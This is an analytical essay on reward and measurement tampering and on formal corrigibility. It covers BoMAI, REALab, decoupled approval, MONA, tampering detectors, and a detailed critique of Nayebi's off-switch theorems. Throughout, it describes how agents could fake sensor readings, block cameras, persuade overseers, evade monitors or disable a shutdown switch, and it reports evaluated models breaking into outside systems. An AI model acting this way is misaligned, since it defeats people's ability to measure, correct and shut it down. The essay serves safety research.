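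The protected measurement can also be a poor guide to what people want. The models scored 18 points lower on average on hidden cases than on the cases they could see, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points when asked to predict them. This gap shows why the hidden cases have to stay hidden, since an agent that could consult them repeatedly would start fitting its work to them too. The gap isn't evidence of cheating, because an honest engineer who tests only on the examples provided could produce a similar one.

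This set-up assumes the agent can't reach the grading machine, the hidden cases or the people who run them. The agents had no live internet access and could only search a saved copy of the web. An agent that needs to send emails or manage a company's servers can't work under those conditions.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an isolated agent that maximises only the reward for the current episode. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If someone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives 0 for any remaining steps.

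Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.5 at each. If BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after step 4 and do something outside, it collects a total of 2 instead of 5. Whatever the operator does outside comes too late to affect that episode's reward.

In a causal influence diagram of this arrangement, no path runs from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it is maximising. Cohen and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because the agent plans with a learned model, which may be wrong. The agent might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, even after the episode ends. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes the memory. Past data may not rule out this false belief, as with the camera and the magic box.

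Their solution is to make the agent prefer models that need little memory. Each candidate model has ℓ cells of working memory for predicting what happens during an episode, and unlimited memory for updating the world between episodes. The model's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need extra cells. If β is ½ and such a model needs 20 more cells than a rival, its prior weight is about a million times smaller, other things being equal.

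Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the reward it predicts matches some real feature that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. They prove that

lim P(from some episode onwards, every model BoMAI plans with is benign) = 1, as β → 0.

The proof has three steps:

1. BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour almost perfectly.
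2. If β is small enough, the chosen model eventually uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world, with a probability that approaches 1.
3. By assumption, any accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than that. The chosen model must therefore be benign.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption in its third step, which rules out a model that simplifies the room slightly and uses the memory saved to keep track of something outside. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption with data from a public leaderboard of learning agents, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments. The data are consistent with the assumption, but those agents were not choosing between the two kinds of model at issue here.

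The theorem also requires the true environment to be among BoMAI's hypotheses, and it guarantees nothing about the episodes before the chosen model becomes benign. Nobody knows how many such episodes there will be or how small β has to be.

Two further assumptions concern the equipment. The room must be sealed against every way information can travel, and the paper includes a design that blocks all the known ones. The computer must also be free from tampering, which Cohen and colleagues say all results in computer science assume. The assumption is more demanding here because the agent may have an interest in altering the computer's memory, which is the reason for the memory penalty.

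The operator is in the room with BoMAI, so the agent can influence the operator's judgement. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, and they need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can spot errors. Cohen and colleagues argue that this kind of deception isn't dangerous, because people can discover a bad answer and adjust the procedure. They also suggest asking BoMAI for the best argument against its earlier proposal. But an operator who leaves the room with a convincing, harmful plan can still do damage with it, even if the agent had no incentive to cause it.

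### When rewards are blocks on the floor

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that researchers at DeepMind built to test agents that can tamper with their feedback. In an ordinary simulator, the reward arrives through a channel that the agent can't touch, but in this one, feedback reaches the agent only through physical objects called registers.

The main kind of register is a pair of blocks, and its reading is the distance between them along one axis. Suppose the base block is at 0 and the feedback program puts the second block at 1 to signal a reward of 1. If the agent pushes the second block to 6, the reading is 6 until the program next moves that block. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −5, the reading is also 6, but the error is permanent because the program doesn't detect that the base has moved. The next time it signals 1, it puts the second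 block at 1 again and the reading is still 6.

The simulator keeps a separate record of the true reward, such as the number of apples the agent has collected, and uses it only to evaluate the agent. Researchers can therefore measure exactly how far the agent's readings differ from what it achieved, but they have no such record for a robot in a warehouse.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab to test a method that separates the action an agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. At each step, the agent takes an action a drawn from its policy. It also independently draws a second action k from the same policy and asks the supervisor to rate it. The learning algorithm then uses that rating to adjust the probability of k.

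Suppose the agent either collects an apple, which the supervisor rates 1, or pushes a block, which the supervisor rates 0. Pushing the block adds 5 to the rating the agent reads. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action being rated | Average reading, ordinary feedback | Average reading, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the apple | 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 6 = 3.5 |
| Push the block | 5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5 |

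The agent learns to push the block under ordinary feedback. With decoupled feedback, pushing raises the ratings of both actions by the same average amount, so collecting the apple remains 1 point ahead.

The same reasoning works for any policy π that policy-gradient training adjusts. If the reading is δ(s, k) + b(s, a), where δ is the honest rating and b is the corruption, then the corruption contributes

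E[b(s, a)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

to the expected change in the policy. The expectations separate because a and k are independent. The second one is always zero because probabilities add up to 1, so the corruption has no effect on average. In the experiments, ordinary learners tampered with the blocks, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned to do the task.

Decoupled approval assumes that the agent can distort ratings in general but can't raise the rating of a particular action. This is more plausible when the distortion comes from a loose block than when it comes from persuading a person. Suppose that pushing the block persuades the supervisor to rate block-pushing 6 and apple-collecting 0 for that step. If the agent pushes with probability p, the average ratings are 6p for pushing and 1 − p for collecting. Pushing gets the higher average rating whenever p is above 1/7, and training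 then makes it more common. If the persuasion lasts, the agent may need to persuade the supervisor only once. The supervisor must also be able to judge actions before seeing their results, because the method gives no credit for consequences that the supervisor didn't foresee.

### Approving one step at a time

*MONA* (2025), the training method that rewards each action with an immediate reward and an overseer's approval, also depends on such judgements. Its tests include a small gridworld where an agent earns reward for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in just one, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An ordinary learner learns to block the camera's view with one box and then push in the others unseen. The MONA agent pushes in one box, because blocking the camera would bring reward only at later steps and its training gives no credit for that.

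In another experiment, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. Ordinary training encourages it to write tests that are easy to pass. Under MONA, the overseer judges how good the tests are, so the model gains nothing from making its later work easier.

MONA's protection covers plans that need several steps. An agent that can change its score with a single action, such as writing to an unprotected file, still has a reason to do so under MONA. The overseer could withhold approval from such an action, but only if it recognises what the action does. If the overseer learns to approve of whatever has led to high scores in the past, its approval may encourage the multi-step plans that MONA was meant to prevent.

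Agents trained this way may also miss good strategies. If an unusual first step would save a week of work but the overseer can't see why, the agent has no reason to take it. Developers therefore have some commercial incentive to let the overseer consider results, which would weaken the guarantee.

### Several sensors

Designers who can't isolate a sensor can add others. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly detects a diamond in 1% of cases. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong in one case in a million. But if half of each sensor's errors have a common cause, such as a glass imitation that all three detect as a diamond, all three are wrong in about 0.5% of cases, 5,000 times as often.

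Using different kinds of sensor helps because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. A scale under the goal area could detect that a picture of a diamond weighs too little. But the robot could put a stone on the scale. If the same computer stores all the readings, the robot could also bypass every sensor by editing one file. The majority-vote result for corrupt rewards has the same limit.

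### Detecting what the sensors miss

An agent that can fool every sensor may still distinguish the real diamond from the fake one in its own model of the world. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets to test whether this helps detect tampering. One is based on the diamond in the vault. Each example describes a situation and includes several measurements that indicate whether the desired outcome occurred. The detector can use a language model that predicts the measurements accurately, and must identify the cases where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur.

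The detector has reliable labels only for simple cases without tampering. It can learn about tampering from cases in which the sensors disagree. If two cameras show a diamond and the third shows an empty floor, something has probably interfered with the first two. The detector can learn how the model represents that interference and then look for that representation when all three cameras agree.

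Roger and colleagues found techniques that did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets, although none reached the best possible performance. Using disagreements between sensors works only if some tampering attempts partly fail, and a more capable agent that always tampers successfully with every sensor leaves no such examples. The method also requires complete tampering to resemble partial tampering inside the network.

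Later work on mechanistic anomaly detection looked for unusual activity inside models without using examples of tampering. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors on models they had trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston et al. concluded that the methods might be useful where the stakes are low.

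How people use a detector matters as much as how accurate it is. A detector that catches 95% of tampering is valuable if its alarms go to an investigator. If developers instead lower the reward whenever it raises an alarm, tampering increases the reward only in the 5% of cases the detector misses, and training strengthens whatever leads to those cases. Google's accident with Gemini's reasoning shows how this can happen with a text monitor. A detector that reads internal activity may be harder to evade, but it doesn't remove the incentive to evade it.

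The planted files that Roth and colleagues used avoid false alarms because the software records an access only when one happens. But a capable agent could recognise the trap and cheat in some other way.

### Does isolation work for more capable agents?

Cohen and colleagues argue that their design would hold even for an all-knowing agent. If nothing outside the room can affect the current episode's reward, greater intelligence doesn't give the agent a reason to reach outside. On this view, people have to build the room correctly and keep each episode's rewards separate from later events, but they don't have to outwit the agent at every step. The OWE-Bench results support a more modest version of this view, since some current frontier models tried to profit from attacking a separate grader and none succeeded.

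Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defences will last. Kumar and colleagues expect that as systems get better at understanding and changing their surroundings, they will gain more ways to influence their feedback. Roth and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even if no model succeeds in attacking the measurements during a test, later models may find weaknesses that neither the tested models nor the designers knew about.

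The two views may be compatible for some tasks. A grader can be far simpler than the agent it grades. If it only has to run and time a program on a separate machine, engineers can remove most of the connections through which anyone could attack it, and making the agent more capable doesn't add new ones.

Measurements are much harder to protect when they have to come from the part of the world that the agent is supposed to change. REALab gives the example of a personal assistant whose goal is to satisfy its user. The assistant could make the user dependent on addictive games, because a user with predictable preferences is easier to satisfy. Engineers could store the user's ratings on a secure machine, but the assistant would still interact with the user all day and could influence the ratings they give.

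## What does a published safety theorem guarantee once its variables are examined?

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a reward that gives an agent reasons to leave its off switch alone, tell the truth and wait for permission, and proves theorems about agents that maximise it. The paper appeared in July 2025, and Nayebi revised it that November. The latest version, published in a workshop's proceedings in February 2026, corrects the definition of a working switch. The definition needed correcting even though a switch either works or doesn't, which makes it seem easier to protect than a user's opinions.

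### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts shutdown and correction. Nayebi takes five criteria from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues:

- The agent shuts down when asked.
- It doesn't stop people from pressing the off switch.
- It doesn't press the switch itself or get someone else to press it.
- Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

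Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to study when an agent would let people stop it. The agent can take a proposed action immediately, shut itself down, or wait for a human to say ON or OFF.

Suppose the agent gives the action a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1, while shutting down is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.2 on average. If the human always knows which case holds, waiting is worth 0.6, so the agent waits. If the human gives the wrong reply with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, and the agent waits only if e is below 0.4. An agent that is 99% sure the action is worth 1 waits only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time.

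Uncertainty about what people want is therefore a weak reason to defer to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a related objection from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, that an AI unsure of people's preferences can act on its best guess.

Nayebi uses Garber and colleagues' version of the game, in which neither player sees the whole situation. In that version, giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait. Nayebi also lets the agent send the human a message, and looks for a reward that makes waiting the agent's best move however the human behaves.

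### Why one merged reward fails

Nayebi's Proposition 1 is about an agent that maximises a single stream of reward. If the agent shuts down, it earns 0 from then on. It can also take an action called REWIRE, which replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Some states that people consider catastrophic have positive reward by mistake.

Such an agent avoids shutdown whenever it expects to earn more than 0 by continuing. It takes REWIRE if it can, and passes through a catastrophic state if the best rewards lie beyond it. Nayebi concludes that no single reward of this kind can meet all five criteria in every environment that contains these options. The proposition describes an ordinary reward maximiser, which values the rewards it will receive after rewiring. An agent that scored the future with its current reward function would not gain from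 REWIRE in the same way.

In a January 2026 talk on the paper, Nayebi pointed out that a fixed penalty for resisting shutdown isn't enough, because an unlimited task reward can outweigh it. Nayebi's design limits the task reward to between −B and B and gives the safety terms larger weights. It works by capping the task reward and by scoring things that an ordinary task reward leaves out, such as whether the agent asked for permission. Having several rewards doesn't explain why it works, since the design still adds them into one number.

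The game in Theorem 1 doesn't include REWIRE. One of the measures that the newest version suggests for the low-impact term discourages changes to the agent's values.

### Five terms and their weights

The agent maximises

U_A = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with the weights in decreasing order. The terms are:

- **U₁, deference:** 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without asking or shuts itself down.
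- **U₂, switch access:** minus the amount by which the agent's move changes the expected chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- **U₃, truthfulness:** 1 if every message the agent sends is true and −1 otherwise.
- **U₄, low impact:** minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works, again compared with doing nothing.
- **U₅, the task:** the value of the action if it goes ahead, or of stopping if it doesn't.

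The weights must satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,
α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,
α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅.

Here c_min is the smallest nonzero impact penalty that can occur. For example, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions when B = 1 and c_min = −0.5.

Theorem 1 concerns a single round. Its central argument is that the worst score for waiting is higher than the best score for not waiting, taking U₂ to be 0 in both cases. If the agent waits, sends a false message, has the greatest possible impact and does as badly as possible at its task, it scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. If it doesn't wait but everything else goes perfectly, it scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3.

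This improves on the original game. The agent doesn't need to trust the human's judgement or be unsure of its own, and more confidence in its plan gives it no reason to skip the question. The designer can also check the weights before running anything.

The theorem also states that every optimal agent leaves the switch's expected chance of working unchanged, sends only true messages and incurs no impact penalty, and then does its task as well as those limits allow.

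None of this guarantees that the agent is useful. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, stopping is worth −1 and the human approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible agent produces −2. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi also assumes that the human says OFF whenever the action's expected value is below that of stopping, and that stopping is not harmful on average.

Nayebi describes the framework as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The restriction to that game matters because Holtman (2019) had already designed a safety layer for utility-maximising agents in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes".

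### A switch that can't be broken

The July version defines the switch in terms of a transition function f. If the world is in state s, the agent waits and the human says OFF, the next state is f(s, wait, OFF). Nayebi defines the shutdown region as the set of all states reached in this way, together with those reached when the agent shuts itself down. The switch works in state s if f(s, wait, OFF) lies in the shutdown region. It follows that:

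1. f(s, wait, OFF) is in the shutdown region for every s, because the region contains all such states by definition.
2. The switch therefore "works" in every state, so U₂ = −|1 − 1| = 0 whatever the agent does.

Suppose someone has cut the wire to the switch, so the agent keeps running after the human says OFF. The resulting state belongs to the shutdown region because it follows a human saying OFF. The agent could cut the wire itself and lose nothing under U₂.

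The problem doesn't show up in the proof because the step on switch access is correct under this definition. Waiting never disables the switch, so U₂ is 0. Preserving the switch is supposed to be the agent's second priority, but its weight, α₂, appears in none of the three conditions.

In the newest version, Nayebi repairs the definition by splitting each state into the state of the environment and a separate status for the agent, ON or OFF. The shutdown region contains the states in which the agent's status is OFF. If the wire is cut, the human's reply leaves the status at ON, so the switch counts as broken. With the example weights, an agent that cuts a working wire now loses 7 points, more than the 2 points by which its task score can vary.

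The repair gives U₂ content, but waiting no longer guarantees a score of 0. Suppose the only action available would finish the job and cut the wire, and the human approves everything. The agent waits, the human says ON, and the action cuts the wire, so U₂ is −1 even though the agent followed the optimal policy. This contradicts the theorem's claim that U₂ is always 0. Waiting is still optimal. The truth of a message doesn't depend on whether the agent waits, so U₃ can be left out of the comparison. The worst score for waiting is then 10 − 7 − 5 − 1 = −3, while the best score for not waiting is −10 + 1 = −9. The claim about the switch needs a further assumption, such as that no action the human might approve would damage it. An agent with several actions to choose from would have a strong reason to propose a harmless one.

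### What the repaired term still misses

U₂ penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, including an improvement. If the switch is broken, leaving it broken scores 0 and repairing it scores −1. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes a corrigible AI as one that "even fixes the switch if it breaks". An agent with Nayebi's reward and the example weights would lose 7 points for repairing it. Nayebi intends U₂ to preserve access to the switch rather than increase it, which stops the agent from collecting more and more ways to be shut down.

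The comparison also covers only one step. Suppose the agent proposes a software update that will disable the switch three rounds later. Right after the update, the switch still works, so there is no penalty. In the round when the switch fails, it would have failed even if the agent had done nothing in that round, so again there is no penalty.

The probabilities in U₂ are the agent's own predictions. If the agent doesn't know that a cable supplies the switch, it can propose cutting the cable without expecting a penalty. Nayebi argues that U₂ and U₄ would penalise an agent for proposing a flawed sensor, because the environment determines what would happen if the agent did nothing, and suggests using separate monitors to estimate this. But the comparison also depends on the agent's prediction of what happens after its move. The monitors are themselves measuring equipment that someone has to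 protect.

Nayebi's game with many rounds contains a version of the original problem, because its rules make the agent shut down whenever either player chooses OFF. Every policy therefore meets the criterion "shuts down when asked", including one that never waits and so never gives the human a turn. The switch works by assumption, so the theorem can't show that an agent would keep it working.

### Who can check whether a message is true?

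U₃ has a clear definition. Each message corresponds to a set of situations in which it is true, and the agent scores 1 if the actual situation is in that set. But the situation includes the hidden state S, which neither the agent nor the human can see, so nobody in the game can calculate the score.

This affects the proof as well as its application. The July proof takes a policy that sometimes sends false messages and replaces each false message with a true one or with silence, leaving the true ones unchanged. An agent that is unsure of the facts can't do this because it doesn't know which of its messages are false.

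Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a plan is safe. The human approves the plan only if the agent says "the plan is safe". A safe plan is worth 1, an unsafe one −1, and stopping 0. Suppose also that the plan affects neither the switch nor any of the impact measures. With the example weights, the expected scores are:

- If the agent says "the plan is safe": 10 + 6 × 0.98 + 0.98 = 16.86.
- If the agent says nothing: 10 + 6 + 0 = 16.

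The agent makes the statement, which is false 1% of the time. In this example it would speak whenever the chance of being wrong was below 1 in 14, or about 7%. That is reasonable behaviour for an honest adviser, but it contradicts the claim in Theorem 1 that an optimal agent's messages are always true.

A designer could restore the guarantee by ranking the terms in strict order of priority, so that the agent considered its task only when two options were exactly equal in deference, switch access, truthfulness and impact. The agent would then say nothing about the plan, because silence cannot contain a falsehood.

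A commenter on Nayebi's summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, raised the general form of this problem. An agent that ranks its goals strictly and maximises expected values will in practice attend only to its top goal, because under uncertainty two options almost never tie exactly on that goal. The commenter thought the scheme would need an agent that looks only a short way ahead and is certain about the facts that matter within that time.

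Nayebi replied that the four safety terms are one-step tests and that only the task has a long horizon. For example, the agent satisfies U₁ in each round by waiting. The reader accepted that the formalism achieves this and said the challenge was to build an AI that is short-sighted in the right way.

The reply works well for U₁, since the agent knows whether it is waiting, but less well for U₃, which depends on the hidden state, and for U₂ and U₄, which depend on predictions. It also doesn't quite match the multi-round theorem, whose agent maximises a discounted sum of all five terms. Such an agent could break a safety rule now to score better on the same rule later, and the proof has to bound the gain from doing so.

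### Stand-ins for language models

The July version called the framework "implementable" and named a way to compute each term for a language model.

| Term | What the theorem scores | Proposed stand-in | Where they can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Whether the agent waits for approval | Log-probability of a stop token, which ends the model's output | The model starts a program, then ends its output while the program keeps running |
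| Switch access | Change in the chance that the switch works | Estimated causal influence, or a KL-based measure of reachability | The estimate leaves out a cable that the switch needs |
| Truthfulness | Whether messages are true of the hidden state | Factual accuracy, checked against retrieved documents | No document records whether this valve is closed today |
| Low impact | Change in the chosen measures | Distance between the model's internal representations | Two very different outcomes have similar representations |
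| Task | Value of the outcome, between −B and B | A reward model trained on human or AI ratings | A persuasive answer gets a high rating but causes harm |

The stand-in for truthfulness might work well for questions about history or chemistry, where documents contain the answer. It is least useful for statements about the agent's own surroundings, such as "the off switch works", and the safety argument depends on those statements.

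In the July version, Nayebi wrote that the truthfulness tests and distance measures worked for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but acknowledged that agents that use tools for hours would need richer data. Nayebi still described the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of estimating the terms accurately. This understates the problem, because an accurate estimate of document-based factuality is still not an estimate of U₃.

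The newest version drops the list and no longer describes the framework as implementable. Nayebi now says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and leaves how to learn the terms to future work.

The low-impact term is also difficult to use in practice, because the third weight condition makes even the smallest impact penalty outweigh the whole range of task rewards. If an action can change the only measure's expected value by 0.001, α₄ must be more than 2,000 times α₅ when B = 1. The agent would then prefer stopping to any task that had the slightest effect on the measure. Nayebi suggests two adjustments for cases where c_min is small. One rounds every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step, which makes the weights manageable but treats a trivial effect as a full step. The other ignores impacts below a threshold τ. This lets the agent do useful work, but an impact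 just above τ still gets a tiny penalty, so the weights might still have to be very far apart.

### How much error does the one-round bound allow?

Theorem 2 covers agents that have learned the reward imperfectly. The *model error* ε_model is the largest difference between the learned score and the true score U_A in any possible history. The *control error* ε_ctrl is how far the agent's expected true score falls short of the best achievable. The agent fails if it doesn't wait, sends a false message or incurs an impact penalty. This list omits damage to the switch because the July proof treats it as impossible while the agent waits.

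The bound uses three safety margins, which measure how decisively each argument in the proof of Theorem 1 succeeds:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 20 − 12 − 5 − 2 = 1,
Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 12 − 5 − 2 = 5,
Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

The probability of failure is then at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) = 3.2 × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

A model error of 0.01 with no control error gives a limit of 12.8%. With these weights, U_A can range from −29 to 17, so an error of 0.01 is about 0.02% of that range. At a model error of about 0.078, the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

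Suppose the learned truthfulness term scores a single false message as true. Its value is 1 instead of −1, and the weight is 6, so the model error is 12. The formula then gives a limit of 15,360%. For any weights that satisfy the conditions, the error is 2α₃ and Δ₂ is smaller than 2α₃, so the formula always gives more than 400%.

The theorem no longer limits the chance of failure. The agent won't necessarily fail, since it might never have a reason to send the message that the learned term misjudges. But a capable agent looking for messages that win approval might find that one.

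According to the abstracts of both versions, each term can be learned to a given *mean-squared* error, whereas the theorem limits the largest error in any history. Suppose the learned truthfulness term misjudges one message in a million and is otherwise perfect. Its mean-squared error is 4 in a million, which would look excellent in a test report, but the model error is still 12. As with other learned rewards, a low average error doesn't provide the worst-case limit that the proof needs.

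### What happens over many rounds?

Theorem 3 extends the bound to T rounds, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per round. An agent that breaks a rule now might gain from it later, so the theorem requires each margin to be larger than the most that could be at stake in later rounds:

Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃ > 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅.

This condition is much stricter than it looks. Because |c_min| is at most 1, Δ₃ is less than α₄. The first four weights are all at least α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄. The condition on Δ₃ therefore requires

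α₄ > 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), which means γ < 1/9.

The limit on γ is even lower when the margins are considered together. For Δ₁ to match Δ₃, α₁ must be well above α₃, so B_max is always more than five times the smallest margin, which requires γ < 1/11. With the example weights, B_max is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below about 0.0085. A reward in the next round is then worth less than 1% as much as the same reward now, which rules out almost any task that needs planning.

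The July appendix gives a looser limit of 1/3 when c_min = −1. Nayebi reaches it by raising α₄ to enlarge Δ₃ while keeping α₄ smaller than the three weights above it. But those weights eventually have to rise too, which increases B_max faster than Δ₃.

For larger discount factors, Nayebi proposes clipping the reward. Clipping only the task reward does not change the limit of 1/11, because the argument for that limit holds for any B. If the designer instead clips the combined reward to between −M and M, two options can differ by at most 2M in one round, while the proof allows for a later loss of 2Mγ/(1 − γ). When γ is ½ or more, that later loss is at least as large as any possible margin.

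Even with a small enough γ, the bound weakens very quickly as rounds are added. The theorem multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. The discounting is responsible for this, since an agent loses very little by breaking a rule in a round that it hardly values. With the example weights and γ = 0.005, the limits are:

| Rounds | Total multiplier on the error | Model error at which the limit reaches 100% |
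|---|---|---|
| 1, by Theorem 2 | 3.2 | 0.078 |
| 2 | about 1,290 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | about 258,000 | 0.000001 |

Nayebi's summary describes the failure probability as growing linearly rather than exponentially with error. That is true for a fixed number of rounds, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

Theorem 3 also addresses gradual loss of control, using a "control meter" that runs from 0 (people have full control) to 1 (they have none). If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever rises above λ in T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). Over 100 rounds, this allows up to a 99.6% chance that the meter passes 0.9. The proof also assumes that no move raises the meter by more than doing nothing would. None of the five terms rewards the agent for meeting that condition, and breaking it isn't on the list of failures.

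The last part of the theorem is meant to show that people are better off than if they had shut the agent down immediately. It requires the total error to be at most a quantity proportional to g − B, where g is the lowest expected task value in any history without a failure. Nayebi notes that this is meaningful only if g is at least B. But B is the highest value the task can have, so g must equal B, and the permitted error is then zero. The agent would have to learn its reward perfectly, plan perfectly and achieve the best possible result in every round.

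This is because the proof pessimistically allows that immediate shutdown could be worth as much as the best possible outcome. If the designers know that shutdown is worth 0, they can replace g − B with g in this part of the argument, and some error becomes tolerable whenever g is positive. The limits on the discount factor would still apply.

The one-round result on benefit doesn't have this flaw. With the example weights and g = 0.5, people benefit on average if ε_ctrl + 4ε_model is at most 0.5/(1.5 × 3.2), or about 0.104.

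### Checking an agent that someone has altered

The theorems assume that the agent keeps its five terms and passes them on to any agents it creates. Nayebi also asks what people could prove about an agent that an attacker has changed. He shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can answer it correctly in every case. For any program P, Nayebi describes an agent that runs P and does something catastrophic only if P stops. A perfect safety checker could determine whether P stops by checking this agent, so no perfect safety checker exists.

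This result rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular agent is safe or from designing agents that are easy to check. Nayebi proposes limiting the check to a fixed number of steps, which is comparable, according to the summary, to the length of real red-teaming tests. Nayebi claims that a randomised program can then quickly decide whether the chance of a violation is zero.

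The procedure in the July appendix runs the agent repeatedly, adds random noise to protect privacy, and reports "safe" if the average rate of violations is below one quarter. This works if the agent either always or never violates corrigibility within the limit. An agent that violates it in one run out of ten usually passes, because its measured rate is about 0.1. Testers could lower the threshold and use more runs, but they can't distinguish a very small chance of violation from none with a finite number of runs.

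Nayebi also says the check can keep a company's model weights private. But in the July proof, the verifier runs the whole test on its own computer, so it needs a copy of the agent or some other way to run it. The verifier also needs a simulator that can determine, at every step, whether the switch would have worked and whether the agent's messages were true.

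## When does a proof about a model hold in the real world?

Nayebi's safety check runs an agent in a simulator, so a "safe" verdict applies to the real agent only if the simulator matches the environment where it will operate. Proofs about ordinary software have the same limit, which computer scientists debated long before anyone tried to prove an AI system safe.

### What a proof of correctness covers

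On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers had not predicted. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that a proof that the station's software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

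Programmers write software for a model of the world that leaves most things out. A traffic light controller, for example, relies on a model of how much metal a vehicle contains and how long it takes to cross. Cyclists get stuck at red lights because a bicycle contains too little iron to trigger the detector. Smith once saw the cross-light turn green when a tractor was only halfway over. A proof that the controller follows its rules would reveal neither fault, because the model contains no bicycles or slow tractors.

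Formal verification checks a program against a model. It does not show whether the model fits the world, and in 1985 Smith found no theory that addressed that question and little agreement on what one would look like. But a computer that lands planes or controls missiles acts on the world, including everything the model omits.

Smith also says that designers are tempted to specify a system by its internal actions, because human behaviour is hard to specify formally. They can then prove that a program will raise the voltage on a certain line by 3 volts, but this doesn't show that it will do what people need, which is to launch a missile only if the attack is real. A reward based on a sensor reading has the same weakness.

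### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to write the model down and make it part of the safety case. Their design has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms.
- A **verifier** proves that an output meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

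The AI system's output takes effect only if it passes the verifier, so nobody has to understand the network that produced it.

A safety specification can be a reward function with an upper limit, but it can also express conditions that reward functions usually can't, such as a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues require that the specification be one a system could in principle satisfy completely. Once a plan satisfies it, the system gains nothing by optimising further, which reduces the pressure that makes proxies fail, although a plan can still completely satisfy a flawed specification.

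The design allows for an imperfect world model in two ways. One is to give the error a probability. Suppose a policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The policy then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. To keep it at 99% for 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001.

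The proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it. As with the error rates of learned rewards, an estimate based on ordinary operation may be far too low for a system that searches through many plans.

The other way is to model a set of things a person might do, rather than predict which one they will do, and have the verifier check the specification against all of them. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second, while people walk at up to 2 metres per second. In half a second the robot covers at most half a metre and a person at most 1 metre. If the robot starts braking while they are more than 1.5 metres apart, it will stop before they can touch, whichever way the person goes, provided they don't run. The drawback is that the robot also stops for people who would never have come near it.

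### Objections to the programme

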